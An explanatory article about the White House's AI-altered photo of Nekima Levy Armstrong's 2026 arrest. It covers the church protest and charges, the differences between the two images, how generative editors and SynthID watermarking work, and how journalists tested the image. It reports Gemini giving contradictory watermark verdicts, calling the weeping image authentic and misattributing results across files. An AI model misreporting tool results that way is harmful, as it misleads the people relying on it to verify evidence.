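# The White House's AI-altered image of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest

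## The church protest, the arrest and the first photograph

On 22 January 2026, the official White House account on X posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer from Minneapolis, under arrest and apparently sobbing. About half an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same photograph, but in her version Levy Armstrong's face is calm. The White House did not say that its picture had been altered. Levy Armstrong was by then a defendant in a federal criminal case over a protest inside a church, and the picture has since become part of the dispute over that case.

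Discussions of the episode often use the terms "deepfake" and "generative image editing". A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered imagery or sound that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Generative image editing uses an AI model to replace part of an existing picture with new pixels, usually from a written instruction.

Levy Armstrong taught law at the University of St. Thomas in Minneapolis from 2003 to 2016. She led the city's chapter of the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, in 2015 and 2016, and ran unsuccessfully for mayor in 2017. GBH (2026) reported that she helped lead protests after the deaths of Jamar Clark, Philando Castile and George Floyd in encounters with police. The city of Bloomington had prosecuted her and ten others over a demonstration at the Mall of America in December 2014, but a judge dismissed the case the following year.

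In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was carrying out Operation Metro Surge, an immigration enforcement campaign in Minnesota that state and local elected officials opposed. Early that month an officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that detains and deports people, shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, in Minneapolis. Administration officials said that the officer acted in self-defence and that Good had committed "an act of domestic terrorism" by driving toward him. Vice President JD Vance called her death a "tragedy of her own making". The Justice Department found no basis for a civil rights investigation into the shooting, but it quickly opened one into the church protest. Two days after the protest, Levy Armstrong said that refusing to investigate killings while threatening to pursue peaceful protesters and journalists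 was "intimidation".

### The protest at Cities Church

Cities Church is a Southern Baptist congregation on Summit Avenue in St. Paul. It listed as one of its pastors David Easterwood, who also led ICE's local field office. Many Baptist pastors have a second job, but Levy Armstrong saw a "fundamental moral conflict" in Easterwood holding both roles and called on him to resign. MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026), published in November, describes him as a high-ranking ICE official "at the time" of the protest, which suggests that he has since left the post.

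The most detailed account of the morning of Sunday 18 January is the government's *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint*, in which Timothy Gerber set out the grounds for arresting the protesters. Gerber was an agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, the agency that also employed the man the protesters had come to denounce. He wrote that he had not included everything he knew, and he attributed Good's death to "her assault on an immigration officer", which is the administration's version of a disputed event. But his account of the protest relies heavily on livestreamed video and quotes Levy Armstrong at length.

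A flyer on Levy Armstrong's Instagram account had invited people to a supermarket car park at 10 a.m. for "Operation Pullup", but the organisers did not publicise the destination. In an interview on the livestream, Levy Armstrong called the operation "clandestine" and said the group goes to a key location where nobody expects it and disrupts "business as usual". She told participants not to sit together in the church. Anyone wearing something that marked them as an activist was to enter after the first wave. The group then drove to the church in a convoy.

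Gerber estimated that about 30 to 40 people entered the church at around 10:30. A woman interrupted the sermon by saying "Excuse me, pastor", and protesters began to chant "ICE out", "Justice for Renee Good" and "Hands up, don't shoot". Some blew whistles. William Kelly, a social media personality, shouted that the building was "the house of the devil". Levy Armstrong told an interviewer inside the church that its members could not "pretend to be a house of God" while sheltering a man who directed ICE agents, and added that she was a reverend herself.

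St. Paul police received calls at about 10:40 and saw the protesters leaving the building shortly after officers arrived. The protesters kept chanting in the driveway for roughly another half hour. Gerber did not say how long they were inside, but these times suggest well under an hour.

Worshippers described those minutes as terrifying. One told the FBI that about fifty members of the congregation were stuck near the front because protesters filled the narrow aisles, and that other protesters blocked the stairs to the childcare area, so parents could not reach their children. Another feared the protesters had guns under their jackets and, when the shouting started, could make out only the word "shoot". A man there with his wife and children thought a mass shooting would feel like this. His wife slipped as she ran from the building and broke her arm. She told police that children were weeping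 and young women sobbing. Members of the group told children their parents were "Nazis" and would burn in hell, according to the affidavit as CBN News reported it.

The church issued a statement on 20 January accusing the protesters of frightening children and using intimidation and threats. Two days later, its lawyers praised the arrests, and one of them, Doug Wardlow, called the protest a "terrible crime". Prominent Southern Baptists argued that compassion for migrant families could not justify violating a sacred space during worship.

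The protesters give a different account. NAACP (2026) said on the day of the arrests that the demonstrators had gathered peacefully. The *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two*, which defendants filed in June, describes "a nonviolent political demonstration" against law enforcement practices that had led to the death of a young mother. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, wrote in January that none of the people the government was then still seeking to arrest had committed acts of violence.

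Much of the dispute is about how to characterise events that both sides broadly accept. Nobody denies that the protesters entered during a service and shouted, and the injury is in a police record. It is less clear whether they threatened or trapped anyone. The affidavit's evidence for that is largely frightened people's recollections and an investigator's reading of video, which no jury has yet tested. The government alleges that Levy Armstrong made one threat by announcing that the time for judgment had come. Jonathan Parnell, the pastor leading the service, told a grand jury that he recognised her words as a quotation from the First Letter of Peter, according to a defence filing described in Burris's *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*. He also said that he rebuked her for them. Levy Armstrong denies making the remark, and her lawyer says that it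 is on none of the recordings.

### The two charges

On 20 January the Justice Department asked the federal court in Minnesota for warrants to arrest eight people on two charges.

- **Conspiracy against rights** (18 U.S.C. § 241). This law applies when two or more people conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate any person" in the exercise of a right under the Constitution or federal law. The penalty is up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.
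- **The FACE Act** (18 U.S.C. § 248). Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act in 1994 in response to violent protests at abortion clinics, and the law also protects places of worship. A person breaks it by using force, the threat of force or physical obstruction to injure, intimidate or interfere with someone exercising religious freedom there.

The two are easy to confuse because the FACE Act appears in the conspiracy charge as well as in a charge of its own. A conspiracy charge has to specify the right at stake, and prosecutors named the free exercise of religion at a place of worship "secured by the FACE Act".

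The application went to Douglas Micko, a magistrate judge, one of the federal judges who handle warrants and first court appearances. He had to decide whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that each person had committed each offence. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re. United States of America*, he found it for only three of the eight: Levy Armstrong, Kelly and Chauntyll Allen, an elected member of the St. Paul school board. He refused to approve charges against Don Lemon, a former CNN anchor who said he had attended as a journalist.

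Micko approved the conspiracy charge against Levy Armstrong and rejected the FACE Act charge. According to *3 arrested after St. Paul church protest released from jail* (Gottfried, 2026), he crossed out the passage about force, threats and obstruction on the arrest warrants and wrote that there was not probable cause for it. A 23 January order by the district judge Laura Provinzino confirms this, describing Levy Armstrong and Allen as facing a complaint of conspiracy under section 241 and mentioning no second offence (*No Detention Hearing or Bail Required for Two Women Charged with Disrupting*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

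FBI Director Kash Patel posted on 22 January that Allen faced a charge under the law against obstructing worship, and GBH repeated the claim, but Provinzino's order shows this was wrong. The records on Kelly conflict. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, Micko approved only the conspiracy charge for all three people, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Modify Conditions of Release* (2026) lists both offences in the complaint against Kelly.

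Micko's decision fits the difference between the two laws. Provinzino accepted the defence's argument that a person can violate section 241 without physical force, while the FACE Act requires force, a threat of force or obstruction. Jessica West, a professor at Mitchell Hamline School of Law, told Gottfried that religious cases under the Act had involved people physically blocking entrances to houses of worship, and she called its use here "quite a stretch". But Gerber had described blocked aisles and stairs. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Levy-Armstrong et al* summarises the later indictment, which contains both charges.

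### The arrest on 22 January

Levy Armstrong knew she was under investigation. Vance had said the protesters would be "sent to prison so long as we have the power to do so". Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said he had offered to have her turn herself in, but that the administration insisted on arresting her. Her husband, Marques Armstrong, said "they wanted a spectacle" and recalled that about 50 agents came.

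The arrest probably took place in Minneapolis, at or near a downtown hotel. The best available evidence is Provinzino's order. She did not name the spot, but she wrote that agents had watched Levy Armstrong coming and going from a downtown Minneapolis hotel on 21 January, and that the two women were still based at a downtown hotel known to federal law enforcement. Noem named St. Paul in her post, but that was the site of the protest.

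Marques Armstrong filmed the arrest in a video of more than seven minutes, which the couple released the next day. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the video. Several federal agents approach, and Levy Armstrong asks them to treat her "with dignity and respect". One agent tells her they have to handcuff her. Another holds up a phone and appears to record. She asks why he is recording and asks him not to.

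"It's not going to be on Twitter," the agent answers, or "on anything like that". He says the agents do not want "to create a false narrative". Levy Armstrong calls the arrest "a significant abuse of power", and the agent replies that he is not there for a political debate. The agents then lead her in handcuffs to a government vehicle. She does not appear to cry at any point in the video.

Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced the arrest on X. She wrote that agents had acted "minutes ago at my direction", in a post quoted by Raw Story's *Judge blocks Trump DOJ from charging Don Lemon in Minnesota*. Bondi wrote that Levy Armstrong had "allegedly" played a part in the protest. In another post she wrote in capital letters that "we do not tolerate attacks on places of worship". The White House account used that line the same morning as the caption to the altered image. Bondi has since left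 office, and by early May Todd Blanche was acting attorney general. Harmeet Dhillon, who launched the prosecution as head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, has also left the department, Burris reports.

Noem's post went up at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, 9:21 in Minnesota. *Fact Check* (Thompson, 2026), written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, quotes the post. Noem wrote that "Homeland Security Investigators and FBI agents" had arrested Levy Armstrong and that Levy Armstrong had "played a key role in orchestrating the Church Riots" in St. Paul. The post continued, "She is being charged with a federal crime under 18 USC 241." It ended by saying that "Religious freedom is the bedrock of the United States" and that "there is no first amendment right to obstruct someone from practicing their religion". Noem named the charge correctly. Unlike Bondi, she left out the word "allegedly"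 and presented Levy Armstrong's role in a "riot" as a fact.

The original photo, which Noem included in her post, shows Levy Armstrong with her arms behind her back beside a person wearing a badge, whose face is pixelated. Levy Armstrong's face is uncovered, and Thompson described it as composed and expressionless. The pixelation was there when Noem posted the photo, so the original had also been edited, but any viewer can see this edit, and it hides an officer's identity without changing what anyone appears to do.

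Brook and Raza do not identify who took this photograph. It could plausibly have been the agent who promised that his recording would stay off Twitter, since he was holding up a phone during the arrest and a government picture of the arrest appeared on X that same morning, but another agent could also have taken it. Either way, the assurance was of little use to Levy Armstrong, because a cabinet member posted a picture of her arrest on the platform the agent had named.

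### Her release

Levy Armstrong and Allen appeared before Micko that afternoon. He ordered their release on conditions that included staying away from the church, having no contact with victims or witnesses, and remaining in Minnesota unless a supervising officer approved a trip. Prosecutors asked for a review, and Micko put the release on hold. The women spent the night in the Sherburne County jail.

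In its request the Justice Department (2026) argued that both women had "fled their local residences" for hotels after the protest and were both a danger and a flight risk. It also cited agents who followed Levy Armstrong on 21 January and saw her roll through stop signs and drive the wrong way down the hotel's alley. The defence answered that the women had moved to hotels in their own community because their home addresses had spread widely and they had received death threats.

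Provinzino ruled for the women on Friday 23 January. She found that the charge was not a crime of violence and that the evidence that they might flee was "simply speculative". She pointed out that both had strong ties to Minnesota and had stayed there although they knew about the investigation. She required them to surrender their passports and rejected the government's request for a $10,000 bond.

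In an audio message recorded that morning during a call from jail with her husband, Levy Armstrong said the administration was persecuting its opponents and had used AI to manipulate images of her arrest. She and Allen left the jail early in the afternoon, more than a day after the White House posted its version of the photograph.

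## How the White House's image differed from the original

The White House account posted its version at 10:54 a.m. Eastern on 22 January, 33 minutes after Noem's post. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* called the altered image "highly realistic" and noted that it has no watermark or other sign of editing. Viewers can notice the change only if they also see the original.

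Journalists began comparing the two pictures the same day. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* showed them side by side. Thompson laid one over the other in an animation made with InVID, a verification plugin. The Guardian built a slider for moving between them, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, recommended to its readers. The Journal's *FACT FOCUS*, an Associated Press fact check, looked for matching details. AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026), Dupré's *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester’s Face So That She’s Sobbing* and Chabria's Los Angeles Times column *Comment* (2026) also describe Levy Armstrong's face and hair in detail.

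| Feature | Original photo | Altered image | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Composed | Contorted, with furrowed brows and a wrinkled forehead | Thompson, AFP |
| Mouth | Closed, with bright pink lipstick | Open, without the pink lipstick | Dupré |
| Cheeks | No tears | Tears running down | Thompson, AFP |
| Hair | Neat braids | Dishevelled braids | Chabria |
| Body | Arms behind her back | The same | Dupré |
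| Agent | Badge visible, face pixelated | The same, including the pixelation | Thompson, The Journal |
| Background | Lights shining through a curtain | The same | The Journal |
| Text | None | "ARRESTED" and a caption | Thompson |

The change to her hair is the least certain difference, because only one columnist noted it. Dupré wrote that everything except the face was the same, and CBS News noticed a difference only in the expression and the tears. Several writers thought her skin looked darker.

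The matching details rule out the innocent explanation that a second photograph caught her crying a moment later. She was walking, so even a short delay should have moved the badge and the curtain lights relative to her head. Thompson's overlay is stronger evidence because it shows the same pixelation on the agent's face in both pictures. Someone added that pixelation after the photograph was taken, so whoever made the altered image almost certainly started from the pixelated version, not the camera's file.

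The editor may have copied the pixelated file from Noem's post, or the Department of Homeland Security may have sent it to the White House earlier. An overlay cannot show which happened or identify the editor. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that image search tools indicated the original photo first appeared on Noem's account and the altered image on the White House's, so there is no sign that the White House picked up a fake already in circulation.

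Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, then shared Noem's post of the original image, according to The New York Times' *White House Posts Photo Altered to Show Arrested Minnesota Protester Crying* (2026). Vice President Vance reposted the altered image.

### The caption

The White House also put text over the picture. The text reads "ARRESTED" and, below that, "FAR-LEFT AGITATOR NEKIMA LEVY ARMSTRONG FOR ORCHESTRATING CHURCH RIOTS IN MINNESOTA", followed by the name of the White House.

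The arrest was real, and the flyer on Levy Armstrong's Instagram account and her instructions to participants are good evidence that she helped to organise the protest. Even a sympathetic column, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump officials used AI to distort a photo of an anti-ICE activist*, describes her as leading the group. But Noem had written that Levy Armstrong "played a key role in orchestrating" the events, and the White House dropped that qualification. Like Noem's post, the caption presented an untested allegation as fact. Burris reported that Levy Armstrong was still contesting the indictment in November 2026.

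"Church riots" is a poor description of the case, which concerns one protest at one church. A riot ordinarily means violence by a crowd, and the magistrate judge had refused to approve the one charge against Levy Armstrong that required force, threats or obstruction. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, called it a "simple disorderly conduct case" in comments to The Intercept. Irene Kao, the St. Paul city attorney, announced on 4 June that the protesters would not face state charges, according to Biblical Recorder's *City attorney refuses to prosecute Cities Church protesters* (2026).

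A decision not to prosecute does not establish that the protest was harmless. Worshippers said they were terrified, and one woman broke her arm. The Philadelphia Inquirer columnist who wrote "It wasn't a riot" also wrote that the protest physically harmed no one, which overlooks her injury.

"Far-left agitator" is a political label, so evidence cannot settle it as it could a factual claim. Levy Armstrong did set out to disrupt a church service, but her politics are not an element of the offence.

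### How a generative editor makes such a change

The White House has not disclosed which tool it used or what instructions the tool was given. On the day the image was posted, AFP reported that it was unclear whether the editor had used AI or other software. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that AI was likely but the method was unclear. Tests for Google's hidden watermark gave inconsistent results. The New York Times asked two widely available AI tools, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, to alter Noem's photo, and got pictures nearly identical to the White House's. A consumer tool could therefore have made the image, though the Times's test does not prove that one did.

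The written instruction for such an edit could have been as short as "make her sob, with tears on her cheeks". The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one such editor works. Other editors differ in their details, but if the White House had used this one on Noem's photo, it would have worked as follows.

1. A model that handles both text and pictures processes the photo and the instruction together. It converts the instruction into numbers that represent its meaning.
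2. A separate encoder compresses the photo into a compact grid of numbers called a latent. It shrinks each side by a factor of 16 and stores 64 numbers at every remaining position. A photo 1,024 pixels square becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, or about 262,000 numbers in place of roughly 3.1 million colour values. The latent preserves the layout and much of the fine detail, such as the badge and the curtain lights.
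3. The system starts a new latent from random noise. A neural network removes the noise in stages, guided by the instruction and by the compressed photo. The full model takes 40 stages, and a faster version takes four. Levy Armstrong's new expression forms here.
4. A decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels, and the user receives a complete new picture.

The network learns to remove noise by practising on pictures that engineers have deliberately spoiled. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, give the standard formula for the spoiling:

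z_t = √α_t · z_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here z_0 is the latent of a clean picture, ε is random noise, and α_t sets how much of the picture remains at stage t, from almost none when α_t is near 0 to almost all when it is near 1. In training, the network estimates ε from the noisy latent and the accompanying text, and engineers adjust the network to reduce the error.

This kind of editor generates every pixel anew, including those that show the agent and the curtain. The agent and the curtain look the same partly because the compressed photo guides the whole process. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which covers an earlier model, found that supplying an input image in this form helped preserve its appearance and structure. The newer model's training also rewards leaving unedited regions unchanged.

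Another method, called inpainting, regenerates only a selected area and fits it to the surrounding pixels. The editor could have selected just Levy Armstrong's face. Either method can produce a background that looks the same as the original, so the matching badge and lights do not show which one the editor used.

Generative image editors also make changes nobody requested. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model beautifying a person in one picture and moving an elephant in another. The missing lipstick may be a change of this kind. To turn a closed mouth into a sobbing one, the model has to generate new lips, and it may not reproduce their colour. The same could be true of the braids, if they did change. But a person could also have requested either change to make her look more distraught.

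Before these tools existed, someone would have had to make the edit by hand in a program such as Photoshop. They would have had to paint in teeth and shadow to open the closed mouth, reshape the cheeks and brow, and add tears that matched the lighting. A result this realistic would have taken a trained retoucher probably at least an hour. Zang and colleagues describe the reliance on manual operations as a significant barrier for users, and contrast it with "one-sentence" editing. They add that the first AI editors, which used an older type of network, mostly made coarse changes within narrow domains.

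The speed of the White House's post is weak evidence that it used AI to alter the photo. Bondi announced the arrest at 9:28 a.m., by her account minutes after it happened, so roughly an hour and a half passed between the arrest and the 10:54 post. A fast professional who received the photo early might have edited it by hand in that time.

### The darker skin

The New York Times reported that Levy Armstrong's skin "appears to have been darkened". Chabria and the Philadelphia Inquirer's columnist had the same impression. EFF stated as fact that the White House had darkened her skin, and argued that the only reason to do so would be to reinforce racial prejudice. Levy Armstrong also said the image showed her with "darkened skin", and compared it to racist caricature. Thompson, AFP, CBS News and Dupré described the changes to her face without mentioning her skin colour.

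These are all judgements by eye, and none of the accounts includes a measurement. The eye is unreliable here because a wrinkled forehead and an open mouth create their own shadows. An analyst could easily measure any darkening by comparing the colour values of the same patches of her skin in both pictures, then doing the same for the curtain and the agent's clothing. If everything became darker, the cause was probably something that affected the whole picture, but if only her skin did, the change was specific to her.

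Compression is unlikely to have caused the darkening. Saving a picture in a compressed format can shift its colours slightly, but the shift affects the whole frame, and nobody reported that the agent or the curtain had become darker.

A generative editor's encoder can also shift colours. *Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a picture loses detail and changes colour each time an editor compresses and decodes it. Editing models also alter pictures gradually even when told to leave them unchanged. However, the severe damage in the paper's tests came from many repetitions, and a single edit should do much less. The paper also finds that unwanted drift tends to be weak and widespread, while a requested edit tends to be strong and local. A clearly visible darkening of one person's skin looks more like a requested edit.

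The model may still have darkened her skin while redrawing her face, without being instructed to. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three image editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, none of which asked for a change of skin colour, and obtained 5,040 pictures. The editors often changed skin colour anyway, but they usually lightened it. Between 62 and 71 per cent of the results had lighter skin, depending on the editor. The figure was 72 to 75 per cent for portraits of Black and Indian people and 44 per cent for portraits of white people.

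AI models did that scoring. Human raters saw a smaller shift in a sample of the same pictures. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin, their ratings averaged about 3.2, compared with about 3.5 to 3.6 for the AI models on that sample. The human ratings also differed by race, in a direction consistent with the AI scores.

The average shift towards lighter skin that Seo and colleagues found is a weak reason to doubt that the darkening was an accident. They did not test Gemini or Grok, and their instructions concerned occupations and conditions such as disability, not weeping. Individual pictures can also still come out darker despite the average. Several observers saw a darker face, and that deserves some weight, but EFF's claim about the motive goes beyond the available evidence.

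The New York Times recreated the image with Gemini and Grok, but it did not report the wording of its requests or the skin tone in its copies. If asking only for tears also darkened the skin, it would be much more plausible that the White House's image was darkened by accident. Anyone with Noem's photo could test this by repeating the experiment and measuring the skin tone.

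## How the alteration was detected, and what stayed unknown

Thompson's overlay shows that the two pictures come from one photograph, but it cannot show which face is real. In principle, someone could have edited a real picture of Levy Armstrong weeping to make her look calm. Other evidence makes that very unlikely, and much of it was available on the day of the arrest.

The White House's response is some of the best evidence that the photo was altered. On 22 January Thompson emailed its press office to ask whether it had altered the photo and, if so, why. By 3:32 p.m. Eastern, less than five hours after the White House's post, she had added the reply to her article. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, neither denied the alteration nor explained it, and wrote that "the memes will continue". AFP reported that he had "tacitly acknowledged" the change. A press office accused of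 publishing a fake would normally deny it if the picture were genuine.

### Her behaviour during the arrest

Jordan Kushner, Levy Armstrong's lawyer, said he was present at the arrest and that she was "completely calm and composed and rational". Because he represents her, his word alone could not settle the matter. But he also said, in comments The Journal published the same day, that her husband had filmed the arrest and would soon release the video, and a lawyer would be unwise to promise footage that contradicted him.

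Brook and Raza saw no crying in the video, which supports Kushner's account. But the video may not include the moment the photograph was taken, and it alone doesn't show whether Levy Armstrong cried before or after the recording.

The overlay resolves most of that uncertainty. Both pictures show the same instant, when she can have had only one expression, and the video makes a calm one much more likely. An analyst could test this further by looking for the moment in the video when she and the agent stand as they do in the photograph. The agent who held up a phone may also have recorded her face, and that footage would be especially useful because it would come from the government.

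### Where each picture first appeared

A reverse image search reduces a picture to a short numerical fingerprint and looks for similar fingerprints among the images the search engine has collected from the web. The Intercept ran these searches and found no copy of either picture older than the posts by Noem and the White House.

This fits the times on the posts and counts against the idea that Noem's picture, with the calm face, was the edited one. If it were, the genuine photograph would have had to remain unpublished until the White House posted it half an hour later.

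The search results cannot show who made the altered image. Search engines cover only public pages they have indexed, so they would miss a picture that someone sent to the White House in a private message or posted briefly and then deleted.

### The New York Times's checks

The New York Times ran both pictures through Resemble.AI, a commercial AI detection system. The newspaper reported, in a passage EFF quoted, that the system classified Noem's image as real and detected signs of manipulation in the White House's.

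Detectors of this kind look for statistical traces that editing or generation tends to leave in a picture, and they can both flag unaltered pictures and miss altered ones. Testing both pictures helped because both came from posts on X and included the pixelated agent, so neither the site's compression nor the pixelation can easily explain why the results differed. The White House's caption might explain it, since a detector could register the large letters laid over the photograph as manipulation. Repeating the test on a crop of her face without the lettering would remove that doubt.

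Even a perfect detector of this kind might not identify the tool. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues argue in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that detectors are generally less reliable than watermarks and usually leave a picture's exact origin unknown. They work for Google DeepMind and the paper describes their own watermark, so they have a stake in the comparison. But their point about origin is sound, because different generators can leave similar traces.

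The newspaper also recreated the edit with both Gemini and Grok, so this check did not narrow down which tool had made the original. In *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?*, the technology site Gizmodo reported trying more chatbots. Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT made the edit, while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused. Grok was out of service at the time.

At least three widely available products could therefore have produced the image. The refusals are weak evidence against the other two, because a chatbot may refuse one request and accept a differently worded one. The tests also don't rule out that someone edited the image by hand.

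### How SynthID marks and recognises a picture

One way to identify the tool was to check the White House's image for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to pictures its AI products generate or edit. If a SynthID detector found the watermark, that would be strong evidence that someone had used Google's AI on the image.

The system consists of two neural networks. An encoder makes small, invisible changes across a finished picture. A decoder later scores how likely a picture is to contain those changes. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any of its image generators.

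Engineers train the two networks together. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as:

minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder and g is the decoder. τ is a randomly chosen everyday alteration, such as compression or cropping, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark in an altered picture, and the second for finding one in a picture that has none. The final condition keeps the mark invisible by limiting d, the visible difference between the marked and unmarked versions, to a maximum of ε, which the engineers set.

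The decoder's score still has to become an answer. Gowal and colleagues do this by comparing it with the scores of reference pictures whose status they know. For the hypothesis that a picture has no watermark, they calculate:

p = (1 + number of unmarked reference pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of unmarked reference pictures. Suppose there are 9,999 of them and four score at least as high as the picture under test. Then p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. An unmarked picture would rarely get such a high score, so a system that tolerates one false alarm in 1,000 would report a watermark. A similar calculation with marked reference pictures shows whether the score is too low for a marked one. When a score is not clear enough either way, the system can decline to answer.

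The mark should survive ordinary handling. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google supplies to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 common alterations. They set the detection threshold to allow about one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked pictures. The detector found the mark in 99.98 per cent of marked pictures when the strength of the alterations varied at random, and in 99.72 per cent at the most severe settings. It found every mark when the alteration was an overlay, such as added text or a logo.

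These tests suggest that adding a caption and posting the picture on X would not normally destroy the mark, but Google ran them itself, and Gemini may use a different version from the one tested. Heavy compression or extensive editing can weaken the mark, according to a survey of detection tools by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters (EBU, 2026).

Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes three possible results when its detector checks a picture for the mark left by Google's AI. If the detector finds the mark, Google's AI created or edited all or part of the picture. An unclear result can mean that the edit was too small to carry a detectable mark. The page says that if the detector finds no mark, Google's AI did not make the picture, though another company's AI might have. That conclusion is too strong, because the same page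 says the detector may miss a mark after many alterations.

### The Intercept's three tests

In January 2026 most people could not use the detector directly. Google told them to upload a picture to its chatbot, Gemini, and ask about it. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) explained that Gemini would check for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" to write a response. Users therefore received Gemini's description of the result, possibly mixed with its own analysis of the picture, and could not see the decoder's score.

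The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three tests that the outlet ran with Gemini on 22 January. In the first, its journalists uploaded three files and asked whether SynthID detected Google's AI in them: the altered image as saved from the White House's post, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's photo. Gemini replied that, based on SynthID's results, Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two. It described Noem's photo as apparently the original.

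The Intercept reported that the White House had used Google's AI. A few hours later, Google said it had no official comment. Minutes after that, a spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result and asked for the exact files, which The Intercept supplied. The spokesperson then asked whether the journalists could get the same answer again.

They tried, and the second reply did not mention SynthID, although they had asked for it by name. Gemini now described the White House's image as "an authentic photograph" and Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", even though she is weeping in the picture they had asked about.

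Less than an hour later, the journalists ran a third test. This time the reply cited SynthID and said that Google's AI had not made the image, but that the tool could not check for other companies' products.

Google never explained the contradiction. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager, said the company was "trying to understand the discrepancy" and asked repeatedly whether The Intercept could reproduce the first result, since "none of us here have been able to". Google also wanted the exact wording of the first question, which the journalists had not saved. They described it and sent the files so that the company could look up the tests in its logs. Jabbari eventually wrote, "Sorry, don't have anything for you." On 24 January The Intercept changed the headline and text of its first story to reflect the conflicting results.

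### What could explain the contradiction

The detector alone is unlikely to have caused the reversed result. A decoder of this kind performs a fixed calculation, so the same file should get the same score each time unless engineers change the software. Google can update its decoder at any time, but the update would have had to come between tests on the same day and happen to reverse this result.

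The trouble more likely came from the chatbot. The second reply shows no sign of a detector result, and the word "stoic" suggests that Gemini had confused the two pictures. The first reply stated that markers in the files indicated the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance", but SynthID can show only that Google's AI processed a picture, not what changed. Gemini may have inferred the change by comparing the picture with Noem's photo, which was in the same upload.

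A later fault in Gemini shows how a chatbot can misreport a detector's results. In July 2026, *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) described four Gemini chats in which Schenk uploaded a genuine item and an AI-made one, one after the other. In every chat, Gemini repeated its conclusion about the first item when asked about the second, even though the screen indicated each time that it was contacting a verification tool. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and his own tests appeared to confirm this.

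The Intercept's results do not fit well with Gemini simply repeating its first finding. If it had, it would have flagged Noem's photo too and given the same positive answer to any later question in the same chat. Gemini could still have confused the files in some other way. The Intercept uploaded three together, and Google's help page now tells users to check one file at a time.

Chatbots are also poor judges of photographs when they have no detector to rely on. Columbia Journalism Review reported a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots, including Gemini, ten pictures by news photographers and asked them to confirm that each was real and identify its place, date and source. The magazine concluded that chatbots often get this wrong. Developers have since replaced the models in that test, but Gemini made the same kind of error in January when it judged the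 altered image authentic.

The evidence slightly favors the view that the altered files had no detectable watermark. The third reply reads like an ordinary negative result, and Google's staff could not get a positive one from the same files. But the first reply cited SynthID and correctly distinguished the two altered files from the original. Google also had a commercial reason not to want its product linked to the image, although admitting a false alarm would have embarrassed it too. The company could have settled the matter by checking whether the detector ran in each test and what score it gave.

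Anyone can now repeat the test without a chatbot, using the standalone SynthID Detector that Kohli (2026) announced on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The detector also recognises SynthID marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). Nobody appears to have published a result for the White House's image.

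A positive result would be strong evidence that someone had used one of those companies' tools, but a negative one would be much less informative. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a clean scan cannot prove that a person made a file without AI. The four companies do not include the maker of Grok, which The New York Times had used to recreate the image. OpenAI adopted SynthID later than Google, so a picture ChatGPT produced in January might not carry the mark.

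### Who made it, and on whose approval

The evidence shows that someone altered the photograph of the arrest to make Levy Armstrong appear to be crying, and that the White House published the altered version. The alteration was most likely made with AI, given how realistic the image is and how easily public tools can reproduce it. The specific tool is unknown.

The person who used AI to alter the image also remains unidentified. NOTUS attributed the post to the White House communications team, but the team could have received the finished image from a contractor, another agency or a supporter. It is also unclear who approved the post and whether that person knew the image was false. Dorr's reply shows that the communications office stood by the image after journalists questioned it, but does not show whether he had seen it beforehand.

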